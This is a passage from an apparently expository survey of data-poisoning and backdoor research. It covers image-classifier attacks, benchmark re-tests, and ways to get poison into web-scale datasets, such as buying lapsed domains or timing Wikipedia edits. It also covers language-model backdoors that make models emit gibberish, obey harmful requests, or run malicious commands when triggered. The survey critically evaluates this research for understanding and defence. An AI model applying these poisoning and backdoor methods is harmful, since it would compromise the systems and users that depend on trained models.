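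This would explain why the poison transfers so widely. The surrogate does not have to resemble the victim closely if both can easily learn the same pattern. Huang and colleagues found that even random noise worked, without any surrogate, if all the images in a class had the same noise pattern. The network learned something useful in the first 15 or so passes through the data, so a victim who stopped training early could avoid much of the damage. The finding stated in the title of *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* also fits this explanation.

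The shortcut account fits error-minimising noise better than error-maximising noise. When Liu and colleagues plotted the noise, the error-minimising kind separated clearly by class and had simpler patterns. Converting the training images to greyscale raised a victim's accuracy from 18% to 91% with error-minimising noise, which suggests that the shortcut was largely colour. With error-maximising noise, accuracy stayed at 10%. JPEG compression removed most of the effect of both kinds, raising accuracy to 81–85%, about the same as training on clean images compressed the same way.

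*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) offers a different explanation, based on mutual information, the quantity used above to compare clusterings. It also found that earlier kinds of noise made on a ResNet-18 varied in their effect on other architectures, from vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, to networks with only two or three layers.

### When the victim learns in a different way

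An attacker may not know how the victim will train on the images. In supervised learning, the network learns directly from the labels. In contrastive learning, it first learns to match altered versions of the same image, as in contrastive clustering, and to keep different images apart. The victim then uses the labels to train a single layer on top. SimCLR, BYOL, MoCo and SimSiam are common methods of this kind, though some don't explicitly compare different images. Supervised contrastive learning also uses the labels in the first stage, to draw together all the images in a class.

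Liu and colleagues altered every CIFAR-10 training image and measured accuracy, in per cent, after each kind of training:

| Noise in the training images | Supervised | Supervised contrastive | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 95 | 91 | 92 | 91 | 91 |
| Error-minimising | 18 | 89 | 89 | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| Error-maximising | 7 | 61 | 75 | 77 | 76 | 75 |
| Made for SimCLR | 94 | 94 | 39 | 87 | 79 | 39 |
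| Made for BYOL | 94 | 94 | 47 | 54 | 38 | 33 |
| Error-maximising, with stronger image alterations | 10 | 25 | 43 | 49 | 49 | 45 |
| Made for both kinds of learning | 37 | 42 | 35 | 39 | 31 | 16 |

Error-minimising noise nearly destroyed the accuracy of supervised learning but lowered that of the contrastive methods by only 2 to 6 points. Noise made for SimCLR barely affected supervised learning, and even against BYOL it lowered accuracy by only 5 points. A wrong guess about how the victim learns therefore weakened the attack far more than a wrong guess about architecture had in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

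One possible reason is that a pattern shared by all dogs does not help a network recognise two versions of the same dog. This cannot be the whole explanation, because supervised contrastive learning does group images by class and still reached 89%. Contrastive methods also crop and recolour their training images heavily, which may weaken the noise, much as converting them to greyscale did. The results for error-maximising noise support this, since accuracy under SimCLR fell from 75% to 43% when the attacker allowed for stronger alterations while making the noise.

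The last row of the table shows the attack that Liu and colleagues designed. It trains one surrogate alternately by supervised and contrastive learning, and adjusts the noise to lower each loss in turn. The contrastive part uses two aims that contrastive methods tend to share, instead of the loss of a particular method. The noise should make the network represent two versions of an image similarly, while keeping the representations of different images spread out.

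This makes the attack depend less on a correct guess, but weakens its effect on ordinary supervised learning. The attack left accuracy at 42% or lower under every method, whereas the best earlier attack left it at up to 49%. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset of 200 classes, the corresponding figures were 5% and 28%. Changing the architecture as well made little difference, with the highest accuracy between 42% and 45% on four other networks. Making the noise took almost 16 hours, compared with 13 minutes for error-minimising noise.

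The surrogate can also differ from the target because the victim starts from a pretrained network. Lu and colleagues (2024) found error-minimising noise much less effective when the victim trained only the last layer. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) tested noise made on a ResNet-18 against several pretrained networks, and the vision transformers resisted best. They kept above 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under one earlier kind of noise. A network that already has useful features is less likely to learn the noise as a shortcut. The paper's own noise, designed with pretraining in mind, did more damage than earlier methods.

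For victims who train from scratch, recent work mostly confirms that the noise transfers. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) used a ResNet-18 to make noise that also worked on a vision transformer and three other newer designs. The noise remained effective after a filter that removes fine detail was applied, although the same filter had raised accuracy under one older method from 14% to 54%. However, *DiffUE* (2026) found that noise loses some of its effect when the victim's architecture differs from the surrogate's.

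### When part of the data stays clean

The damage largely disappears if the victim also has clean images. Huang and colleagues altered different shares of CIFAR-10 and compared a ResNet-18 trained on everything with one trained only on the clean part:

| Share of images altered | Accuracy with all images | Accuracy with the clean part alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| 40% | 93.1% | 92.6% |
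| 60% | 91.9% | 89.8% |
| 80% | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| 100% | 19.9% | – |

Even with 80% of the images altered, the network was slightly more accurate than if it had trained only on the unaltered 20%. The noise made the altered images nearly useless, but the network could still learn from the rest. Liu and colleagues saw the same sharp recovery in accuracy with their own attack.

Success in this design is therefore no evidence that a small amount of added poison would work. In their 2022 paper, Lu and colleagues tested this by adding images with error-minimising noise to clean data, equal to 3% of its size. A ResNet-18 lost 0.19 points of accuracy, about as much as it lost to wrong labels and far less than the 5.54 it lost to poison built for the purpose. In the equation for gradient cancelling, added poison has to outweigh the gradient of the clean examples, but an attacker who alters the whole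 dataset leaves no clean examples.

The surrogate's task is also easier when the attacker alters every training example, because it only has to reveal a pattern that other networks will learn easily. When the attacker instead adds a few bad examples, the surrogate has to predict how they will shift a model despite the thousands of good examples that limit their effect. Wide transfer in one design is therefore weak evidence of transfer in the other.

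One recent result suggests that adding altered images to clean ones can make a network less accurate than training on the clean images alone. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) uses noise meant to raise the lowest error any classifier could achieve on the data. A network trained on a clean half of the dataset reached 91% accuracy, but adding altered images lowered this to 70%. This conflicts with what Huang and colleagues found for their noise, possibly because the methods differ. An attacker would still have to alter a large part of the dataset, far more than 3%.

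Altering a small share of the training images can matter if that share includes every image of one class. Huang and colleagues altered all the training photographs of 50 people in a face dataset of more than 10,000. They generated the noise using a ResNet-18 surrogate and photographs of 100 other people from a different collection, and the victim used another architecture. The trained network recognised the 50 people in clean photographs only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. It could still tell fairly well whether two photographs of these people showed the same person, because it had learned to compare faces from the thousands of others.

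## Independent benchmarks and trials on commercial services

Researchers who invent an attack usually choose the networks, training methods and images used to test it, but a real attacker has no say in how the victim trains. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) re-tested six published attacks under common conditions. The re-test is not fully independent, because one team member, Tom Goldstein, had helped develop three of the attacks, but its results are mostly unfavourable to them.

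### How the published tests differed

Schwarzschild and colleagues first examined feature collision, the convex polytope attack, and two backdoor attacks that use a small patch as the trigger. The clean-label backdoor puts the patch in the training images, but the hidden-trigger backdoor does not.

The original tests were hard to compare. Each feature collision experiment had 30 trials and each polytope experiment had 50, always on the same pretrained networks. The hidden-trigger backdoor had only ten trials on CIFAR-10. The polytope attack could change each pixel by up to 25.5 on a scale of 0 to 255, while feature collision had no fixed limit. Both had been tested only on networks trained with Adam, a common rule for updating parameters, and without the random crops and flips that are now standard.

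Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated the original tests but ran 100 trials of each, each with a random target image and one of ten trained networks. They then changed one condition at a time. The table gives success rates in per cent, with brackets where the original test already met the condition.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
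|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test, recreated | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Crops, flips and rescaled inputs, with Adam | 42 | 37 | – | – |
| The same, with SGD | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4 | (88) | 80 | 18 |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Network pretrained on a different dataset | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Architecture the attacker did not use | 4 | 16 | (86) | 2 |
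| Mirror image of the target | 7 | 40 | – | – |

Standard training practices made the attacks much less effective and the victim networks more accurate. The small network in the feature collision test labelled 74% of clean images correctly under the original conditions, compared with 86% after training with crops, flips and SGD, the simpler update rule that most people use for image networks. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that SGD makes networks harder to poison, but their figures support this only for the polytope attack (for which their main text gives 19% instead of 12%). Feature collision did slightly better with SGD than with Adam, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

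The row for an unused architecture reflects both the attacker's missing knowledge and how hard the target network is to poison. For feature collision and the hidden-trigger backdoor, the unused architecture was ResNet-18, which was hard to poison even when the attacker apparently made the poison on a ResNet-18. Feature collision succeeded 4% of the time whether the attacker used ResNet-18 or a different architecture, so its whole drop from 92% came from the target being harder to poison. The hidden-trigger backdoor fell from 69% to 18% when the attacker used ResNet-18 against ResNet-18, and to 2% when the attacker used a different architecture. For the polytope attack, the unused architecture was MobileNetV2, and there is no direct attack on MobileNetV2 to compare with.

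Dataset size also mattered. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poison at 1% of the training set while enlarging the set from 500 images to 50,000. The polytope attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while the clean-label backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%. An attacker who tests an attack on a small surrogate dataset can't assume that the same percentage of poison will work on a larger one.

### Known and unknown networks side by side

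For the common benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues limited pixel changes to 8 and added two newer attacks, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching. In the fine-tuning test, the attacker had one network pretrained on CIFAR-100, a dataset with different classes from CIFAR-10. The victim froze its pretrained network and trained only the last layer, on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images that included 25 poisoned ones. A "known" victim used the attacker's own network. An "unknown" victim used one of two other architectures. A second version of the test used TinyImageNet. The table gives success in per cent:

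| Attack | CIFAR-10, known | CIFAR-10, unknown | TinyImageNet, known | TinyImageNet, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 49 | 2 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 14 | 1 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 100 | 10.5 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 3 | 0.5 |

Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell by nine-tenths on both datasets when the attacker did not know the network. An appendix gives lower CIFAR-10 figures for the other four attacks, such as 16% and 3.5% for feature collision, but they support the same conclusion.

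Some of the successes on unknown networks may not be due to the poison. Without poison, the two unknown CIFAR-10 networks mislabelled 20–25% of test images. If the target image and the attacker's label are both chosen at random, a clean network will assign that label about 2–3% of the time, since there are nine wrong labels. Unless the benchmark excluded such images, a success rate of 7% is not far above that baseline.

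These figures understate what a better-equipped attacker could achieve, because the attacker had only one surrogate. In a further test with 250 poison images, feature collision using one network succeeded 93% of the time on that network and 17% on unknown ones. Using several architectures changed the rates to 79% on known networks and 69% on unknown ones. It also raised the polytope attack's success on unknown networks from 5% to 37%. Schwarzschild and colleagues do not name the architectures in these ensembles, so the "unknown" networks may have been among them.

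That test also gave the attacker an unrealistic amount of control. Each class had 250 images and all the poison came from one class, so using 250 poison images meant altering the whole class. To see how much one person might control, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class. The most common source supplied 5 to 14 of the first 100 results.

Gradient matching was the only attack that often worked on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch. When 1% of the training data was poisoned using a ResNet-18 surrogate, the attack succeeded 45% of the time on other ResNet-18s, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. No other attack exceeded 4% on any of them. Geiping and colleagues had reported the same rates for ResNet-18 and VGG11 but 36% for MobileNetV2. Each figure comes from 100 trials, so that difference could be due to chance.

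### Some images are much easier to attack

A success rate also depends on which images the attacker wants mislabelled. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes. They tried all nine wrong labels for each photograph and trained eight victim models per attempt with 1% poison. The attacker knew the data, the architecture and the training method.

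The average success rate was 79%, but few attempts were close to average. All eight victims gave the wrong label in 59% of the attempts, and three or fewer did in 17%.

Xu and colleagues wanted to predict which images are hard to attack without running any attack. Their main measure is how often clean networks label the image correctly during training:

$$\text{EPA}=\frac{\text{number of correct answers}}{\text{networks}\times\text{passes through the data}}$$

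Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is the share of correct labels an image receives when a set of networks each label it once after every training pass. Xu and colleagues used 100 networks and 40 passes, so an EPA of 0.9 means 3,600 of the 4,000 labels were correct. An attacker should find it hard to make a network misclassify an image that networks learn early and never forget.

For each class, the study compared the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest, in 72,000 runs in total. Among planes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the high-EPA images and 94% on the low-EPA ones. The finished network's confidence was not a good substitute for EPA. In one comparison, confidence was above 99% for two groups of planes, but the attack succeeded 47% of the time on one group and 91% on the other.

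Adding more poison helped little when the target image was hard to attack. On the ten hardest images, increasing the poisoned share of the data from 1% to 5% raised the success rate only from 64% to 73%. On the ten easiest, poisoning 0.1% of the data was enough for a 70% success rate.

EPA is less useful for ordinary images than these extremes suggest. In a random sample of 200 planes, its correlation with success was −0.14 for gradient matching (about 2% of the variation) and −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope. It failed on TinyImageNet, where gradient matching did worst on the low-EPA images that should have been easiest. The difference between the extremes may also be inflated, because clean networks often mislabel low-EPA images anyway. In a later analysis, Xu and colleagues excluded 1,135 of 9,000 image and wrong-label pairs because a clean network already gave the image that label, but they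 do not mention doing this for the main comparison.

Two other measures take the wrong label into account. One is the size of the smallest single gradient step that makes a clean network give that label. The other is the minimum amount of poison, calculated for the network this step produces with the formula from the 2023 work on gradient cancelling. Both usually identified the wrong labels that were easier to induce. For ships, the average step was 0.119 for the label with the lowest success rate (67%) and 0.085 for the one with the highest (93%). For horses, both measures wrongly rated the harder labels as easier.

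### How averages can mislead

When images differ this much, training many victims for a few images gives a false sense of precision. With $T$ target images and $V$ victims for each, the standard error of the average success rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{T}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{TV}}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between images and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between victims attacked with the same image. Extra victims shrink only the second term. If half of all images always succumb and half never do, ten images with eight victims each give a standard error of 16 percentage points. Eighty independent trials would give 6.

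Geiping and colleagues' results show this effect. Gradient matching succeeded 33% of the time when only the victims cropped and flipped their images. The standard error was 12 points over ten targets with eight victims each, while eighty independent trials would have given a standard error of about 5 points.

Easy images can also make a surrogate look better than it is. Suppose, in an invented case, that poison made on the real target pushes an image with force 10 and poison made on a surrogate pushes with force 6:

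| Force needed to change the label | Poison made on the target | Poison made on a surrogate | Apparent transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (easy image) | Works | Works | Perfect |
| 8 (harder image) | Works | Fails | None |
| 12 (hardest image) | Fails | Fails | Cannot tell |

The surrogate is equally good in all three rows. A fair test of transfer should use images across the whole range of difficulty and report the direct attack's results on the same images. Xu and colleagues did not use surrogates, so how much faster transfer fails on hard images remains untested.

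Choosing classes in advance does not always make an attack look more effective. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' re-test, feature collision succeeded 80% of the time on an original class pair and 92% on random pairs. The polytope attack succeeded 83% and 88% of the time, respectively.

### Trials on Google's training service

Two of the attacks on deep networks have also been tested against Google Cloud AutoML Vision, a commercial service that trains an image classifier on any dataset a customer uploads and hides the architecture and training method. Huang and colleagues tried MetaPoison, using poisoned photographs of dogs meant to make the classifier label a particular bird as a dog. Geiping and colleagues tried gradient matching.

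| | MetaPoison | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| Surrogate | ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 |
| Share of images poisoned | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Target images | 10 | 1 |
| Models trained by the service | 20 | 5 |
| Service gave the attacker's label | Over 15% of the time | 1 time in 5 |

Both trials show that poison made on a surrogate can affect a commercial system whose workings the attacker cannot see, but they give only a rough idea of how often it does. If Huang and colleagues trained 20 models for each amount of poison, a rate above 15% means at least four successes. Four out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 44%, and having only two models per bird widens that range.

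The ImageNet trial covers a single target. In all five runs, the attacker's label was among the service's five most likely answers, but it came first only once, and Geiping and colleagues elsewhere count only a first place as success. The trial also allowed pixel changes of up to 32. In their laboratory tests on a ResNet-18, half as much poison with changes of at most 8 succeeded 80% of the time.

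The experimenters still controlled nearly everything except the training. They uploaded the entire dataset, so they knew every clean image and label and the exact share of poison, and no one else's data diluted the poison. They also submitted the exact target photograph afterwards. In terms of attacker knowledge, they knew the data and the features but not the algorithm or the parameters. Someone attacking a company that uses such a service would usually also have to guess the company's data and get the poison past whoever assembles the dataset.

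### Getting poison into real datasets

In a survey cited by Schwarzschild and colleagues, 28 organisations feared poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied whether outsiders can reach the training data in ten large public datasets, which is a separate question from whether their poison would work.

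Many of these datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images anew. If a domain's registration lapses, a stranger can buy it and serve different images from the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in any of the datasets they priced, which is about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images listed in LAION-400M. They bought a few lapsed domains, served no images from them, and over six months recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

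They also found a weakness in datasets built from Wikipedia. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but the datasets use periodic copies of the site. These copies are made on a predictable schedule, so an attacker can time a malicious edit to be copied before editors remove it from the live page.

To estimate the harm, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M without changing the captions. They then trained a model to match images to text, and it gave a chosen image the wrong label 60% of the time. Attacks meant to get an image flagged as indecent worked over 90% of the time.

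This experiment shows that an attacker can poison data without insider access, but it does not compare a surrogate with a known target. Because the list of addresses is public, the attacker can download almost the same data as the victim and may need no surrogate dataset. The attacker still can't tell who will train on the data, how it will be filtered, or what other data will be added.

Most organisations do not train on such lists, and they often allow narrower access than experiments assume. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* found that most poisoning papers altered a large part of the training data. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) puts the usual share at 10–30% and compares it with practitioners' accounts of their own systems. Only 4.7% of the sample allowed access to both training data and test inputs, which a backdoor needs.

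An attacker may also have access to the training examples but not to their labels. Kaspersky's research site Securelist describes a spam model that trains on email headers, which the company's existing anti-spam engine labels. A sender can choose what to send but has to predict how that engine will label it.

### What incidents reveal about attackers

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already exploited lapsed domains. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, the only suspicious domain belonged to a speculator serving advertisements. They found no case of exploitation in LAION-400M. They warned the maintainers of ten datasets, six of whom have since added a check that downloaded images match the originals.

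Known incidents have mostly involved cruder methods. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. eCampusOntario's *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?* describes how users manipulated it within 24 hours. They could read Tay's replies as they went, so they could experiment on the target itself.

More recent campaigns aim at language models. In *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, Landymore (2026) describes a project that asks website owners to feed faulty code to the programs that collect training data. At its launch in January, it was unclear how many had joined or whether AI companies could filter the code out. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes an online group that got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This may not have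 been poisoning, since a search tool can repeat a web page it has just retrieved even if no model was trained on that page.

Attackers can also tamper with the model itself. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and model files can lead coding agents to run malicious code. Someone who distributes the model file already has its parameters, so a surrogate would add little.

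An incident can show that an attacker had access to the training data, and comparing the system before and after can show that the poison worked. Incidents seldom show what the attacker knew. The attacker might have had a good surrogate or inside information, or might have succeeded after many failed attempts that nobody noticed. The poison is the best clue to what the attacker knew. The bulk mailings against Gmail's filter required little more than knowing that the filter learned from incoming mail. Thousands of photographs with faint, coordinated changes would suggest that someone had optimised them against a model, and investigators could test which public networks the photographs affect most.

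The record is also biased towards attacks that people notice, such as a flood of spam or an offensive chatbot. A successful attack on one chosen image may go unnoticed, so the lack of known cases of surrogate-made poison in these accounts is weak evidence that nobody has tried it.

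## Poisoning that needs no surrogate, and evidence from language models

An attacker needs a surrogate only to optimise poison against a model, and many attacks don't do this. The attacker can give wrong labels to randomly chosen training examples, or add a fixed trigger to some examples and pair it with the output they want. The dictionary attack on spam filters needed only a word list. Such poison cannot overfit to a surrogate, and it takes little effort to make. Building a surrogate is worthwhile only if the resulting poison does more harm than these alternatives.

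### Comparing four versions of the training data

To find out how much a surrogate helps, researchers need to train the target on clean data and on the same data with three kinds of poison. All three attackers should have the same budget, meaning the same number of poisoned examples, the same limits on altering them, the same control over labels and the same number of attempts. The errors in this example are invented:

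| Training data | Target's error |
|---|---|
| Clean data | 5% |
| With random wrong labels | 9% |
| With poison made on a surrogate | 17% |
| With poison made with perfect knowledge | 21% |

The surrogate attack adds 12 points of error and the perfect-knowledge attack adds 16, so the surrogate seems to achieve 75% of the possible damage. But random wrong labels would have caused 4 of those points anyway. Writing $E$ for the error under each attack, the share of the gain from optimisation that the surrogate recovers is

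$$\frac{E_{\text{surrogate}}-E_{\text{unoptimised}}}{E_{\text{perfect}}-E_{\text{unoptimised}}}=\frac{17-9}{21-9}\approx 67\%$$

If random wrong labels had also raised the error to 17%, this share would be zero, but a comparison that left out random labels would still give 75%. Muñoz-González and colleagues found such a case in 2017, when poison made against a convolutional network harmed logistic regression no more than random wrong labels did.

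The share is reliable only if optimisation makes a clear difference. With a standard error of one percentage point in each figure, the 67% is uncertain by about 10 points. If the errors under the three attacks were 9%, 11% and 12%, the share would still be 67%, but uncertain by about 40 points. The share can also exceed 100%, because a search with perfect knowledge may not find the best poison.

Few experiments include all four versions. Xiao and colleagues came close in their work on PDF files, but gave no figure for the gap between the surrogate and perfect-knowledge attacks.

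### 250 documents, whatever the size of the model

Backdoors in language models show how much an attacker can do without a surrogate. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

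Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a fixed trigger and random tokens. The aim was to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured success by comparing the perplexity (unpredictability) of the models' output with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text was visibly degraded.

With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The attack worked about as well on the largest model as on the smallest, even though the 250 documents made up a share of its training tokens more than 20 times smaller (0.00016% versus 0.0035%).

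The attacker needed no copy of the target because the poison did not depend on it. All the models were trained on the same poisoned documents, and Souly and colleagues drew the gibberish from the vocabulary of a public tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. The attack relied only on language models' ability to learn a repeated association. The attacker also did not need to know how much clean text the developer would use. A small model could still help the attacker choose how many poisoned documents to use, since the number that worked on the smallest model also worked on the largest.

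Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model saw, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. The same held for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public interface.

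These are narrow behaviours, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They also did not try optimised poison, so a surrogate might have reduced the number of documents needed.

### Harder aims need more poison

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to implant a harder behaviour and tracked it through later training. Their models operated a computer by typing commands, and the attacker wanted them to download and run a malicious program whenever a trigger appeared. The attacker knew nothing about the architecture, the tokenizer or the clean data. Hu and colleagues pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then trained each model further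 on clean data.

The table gives the percentage of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command:

| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file path containing a company's name | 13.1 | 51.9 | 92.7 |
| A rare string planted in the prompt | 2.1 | 4.0 | 10.5 |

These results came from documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. Documents that demonstrated the behaviour in a conversation did much worse, with 3.2% and 0.0% on the largest model. Hu and colleagues optimised neither kind against a model, so unoptimised poison can vary widely in strength. A fair test of a surrogate should therefore compare poison optimised on it with the best unoptimised poison available.

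An attacker who practised on the smallest of these models would have badly underestimated the danger to the largest. The small model would have been more useful for choosing documents, because those that stated the link worked at least as well as the others at every size.

Success also depended on the amount of poison. For the rare string and the largest model, Hu and colleagues reduced the poison from 0.1% of the data to 0.0005%, or about 2,500 documents, and success fell from 20.0% to 1.4% in single training runs. Those 2,500 documents were ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish, so the number that suffices for one behaviour does not predict the number needed for another. It is unknown whether the number for this harder behaviour would stay constant as the dataset grows, because all the models trained on the same amount of text.

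For lowering a model's general quality, the share of poisoned data matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share $\varepsilon$ of the pretraining tokens at random and measured $\Delta$, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. The results roughly followed

$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. Halder and colleagues proved that $a$ would normally be 2 if the training objective were smooth and training reached its minimum. Poison would then move the parameters by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the loss near a minimum rises with the square of that distance. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, so real pretraining must depart from these conditions.

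If $a$ were 1.5, for example, a tenth of the poison would do about a thirtieth of the damage. A fixed number of random documents would therefore do less and less harm as the dataset grew. Backdoors probably differ because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it does little to correct what the model learns about the trigger, whereas all clean text helps maintain general quality.

### Text optimised on a surrogate

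In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) did optimise text against a surrogate, but as a defence, so that the owner of a dataset could tell whether someone had trained a language model on it. The owner invents a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, and adds text to the dataset that teaches a model to connect them without containing the secret. To find such text, they adapted gradient matching from image networks, with the secret in place of the mislabelled target image.

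They made poison on models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters and tested every combination of surrogate and target size. For the smallest target, they calculated how likely a model that had never seen the poison would be to do as well by chance:

| Surrogate's parameters | Probability by chance |
|---|---|
| 135 million | $8.1\times10^{-4}$ |
| 360 million | $2.5\times10^{-7}$ |
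| 1.4 billion | $3.4\times10^{-11}$ |

Both larger surrogates did better than the one that matched the target, but the probabilities make the difference look more decisive than it is. The test used four secrets, each with a one-token response, and counted a response as correct if it was among the model's ten most likely tokens out of 49,136. The chances of getting at least one, two or three right by guessing match the three figures in the table, so each step up in surrogate size got one more secret right.

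Bouaziz and colleagues also compared their poison with unoptimised text, using a 360-million-parameter model. Optimised poison did better than random text seeded with pairs of tokens from the secret, but inserting the whole secret into the training data worked best. Using a surrogate did help to hide the secret. Bouaziz and colleagues used surrogates and targets with the same tokenizer and basic design, and did not test transfer to another tokenizer.

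### Choosing which examples to poison

Even with a fixed trigger and response, an attacker must decide which ordinary requests to attach them to, and a surrogate could help with that choice. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 100 or 200 clean examples and two to five poisoned ones. They sought three behaviours: refusing a harmless request, answering it with a destructive computer command, and agreeing to a harmful request. The table gives success rates on Llama-3-8B itself, in per cent:

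| Behaviour | Average random set | Best of 1,500 random sets | Chosen set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 4 | 39 | 72 |
| Command | 39 | 76 | 92 |
| Harmful request | 28 | 52 | 67 |

Finding the chosen sets also took 1,500 training runs, so the middle column is the fairer baseline. Comparing a chosen set with an average random one would overstate the benefit of choosing.

Muhamed and colleagues then took ten sets chosen on Llama-3-8B and ten random sets, and used them unchanged to fine-tune nine other models. They measured each model's loss on the response the attacker wanted, which is lower when the backdoor is stronger. Each cell gives the loss for the best of the ten chosen sets, followed by that for the best of the ten random sets:

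| Target | Refusal | Command | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.26 / 0.42 | 0.59 / 0.61 | 0.38 / 0.40 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.01 / 1.99 | 1.94 / 1.78 | 1.41 / 1.38 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.27 / 1.27 | 0.38 / 0.40 | 1.06 / 1.09 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.37 / 1.34 | 2.95 / 2.87 | 0.95 / 1.07 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.66 / 0.69 | 1.43 / 2.19 | 0.79 / 0.63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.59 / 0.59 | 1.31 / 1.25 | 0.75 / 0.78 |
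| Mistral-7B | 0.22 / 0.25 | 0.44 / 0.01 | 0.51 / 0.70 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.50 / 1.53 | 1.35 / 1.53 | 0.58 / 0.69 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 1.05 / 1.01 | 1.70 / 1.65 | 0.71 / 0.64 |
| Chosen set better (before rounding) | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

This is weak evidence of transfer, since nine coin tosses give six or more heads about a quarter of the time. For refusals, nearly all of the chosen sets' average advantage over random sets came from Llama-3.1-8B, which is closely related to the model used to choose them. Results for the command varied most. The chosen sets did much better than the random sets on Llama-3.2-3B, but on Mistral-7B one random set brought the loss almost to zero and no chosen set came close.

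Many of these backdoors were also weak. On Llama-3-8B, strong sets for refusals had a loss of about 0.3, but on five of the nine other models even the best of the ten chosen sets left the loss above 1. An attacker who cannot see the target also cannot tell which one works best on it. Averaged over the nine targets, many of the chosen sets beat the typical random set for refusals and harmful requests, but results for the command were again mixed.

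Muhamed and colleagues did not look for the best sets for each of the nine targets, so it is unknown what share of the possible gain the sets chosen on Llama-3-8B recovered.

To test whether models respond alike to the same poison, they also fine-tuned 11 models on the same ten random sets and correlated the losses for every pair of models. With a correlation of 1, the sets would rank in the same order for both models, so an attacker could find the best set for one by testing the other, even if one was much harder to poison. For refusals, the Llama models' losses were moderately correlated. The other two behaviours showed no clear pattern, and some pairs of models from different families were more closely correlated than some Llama pairs, so choosing a surrogate from the target's family is unreliable.

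The individual correlations are rough because each is calculated from only ten sets. Two unrelated models would show a correlation stronger than 0.65, positive or negative, about one time in twenty, so some of the 55 pairs for each behaviour could exceed that level by chance.

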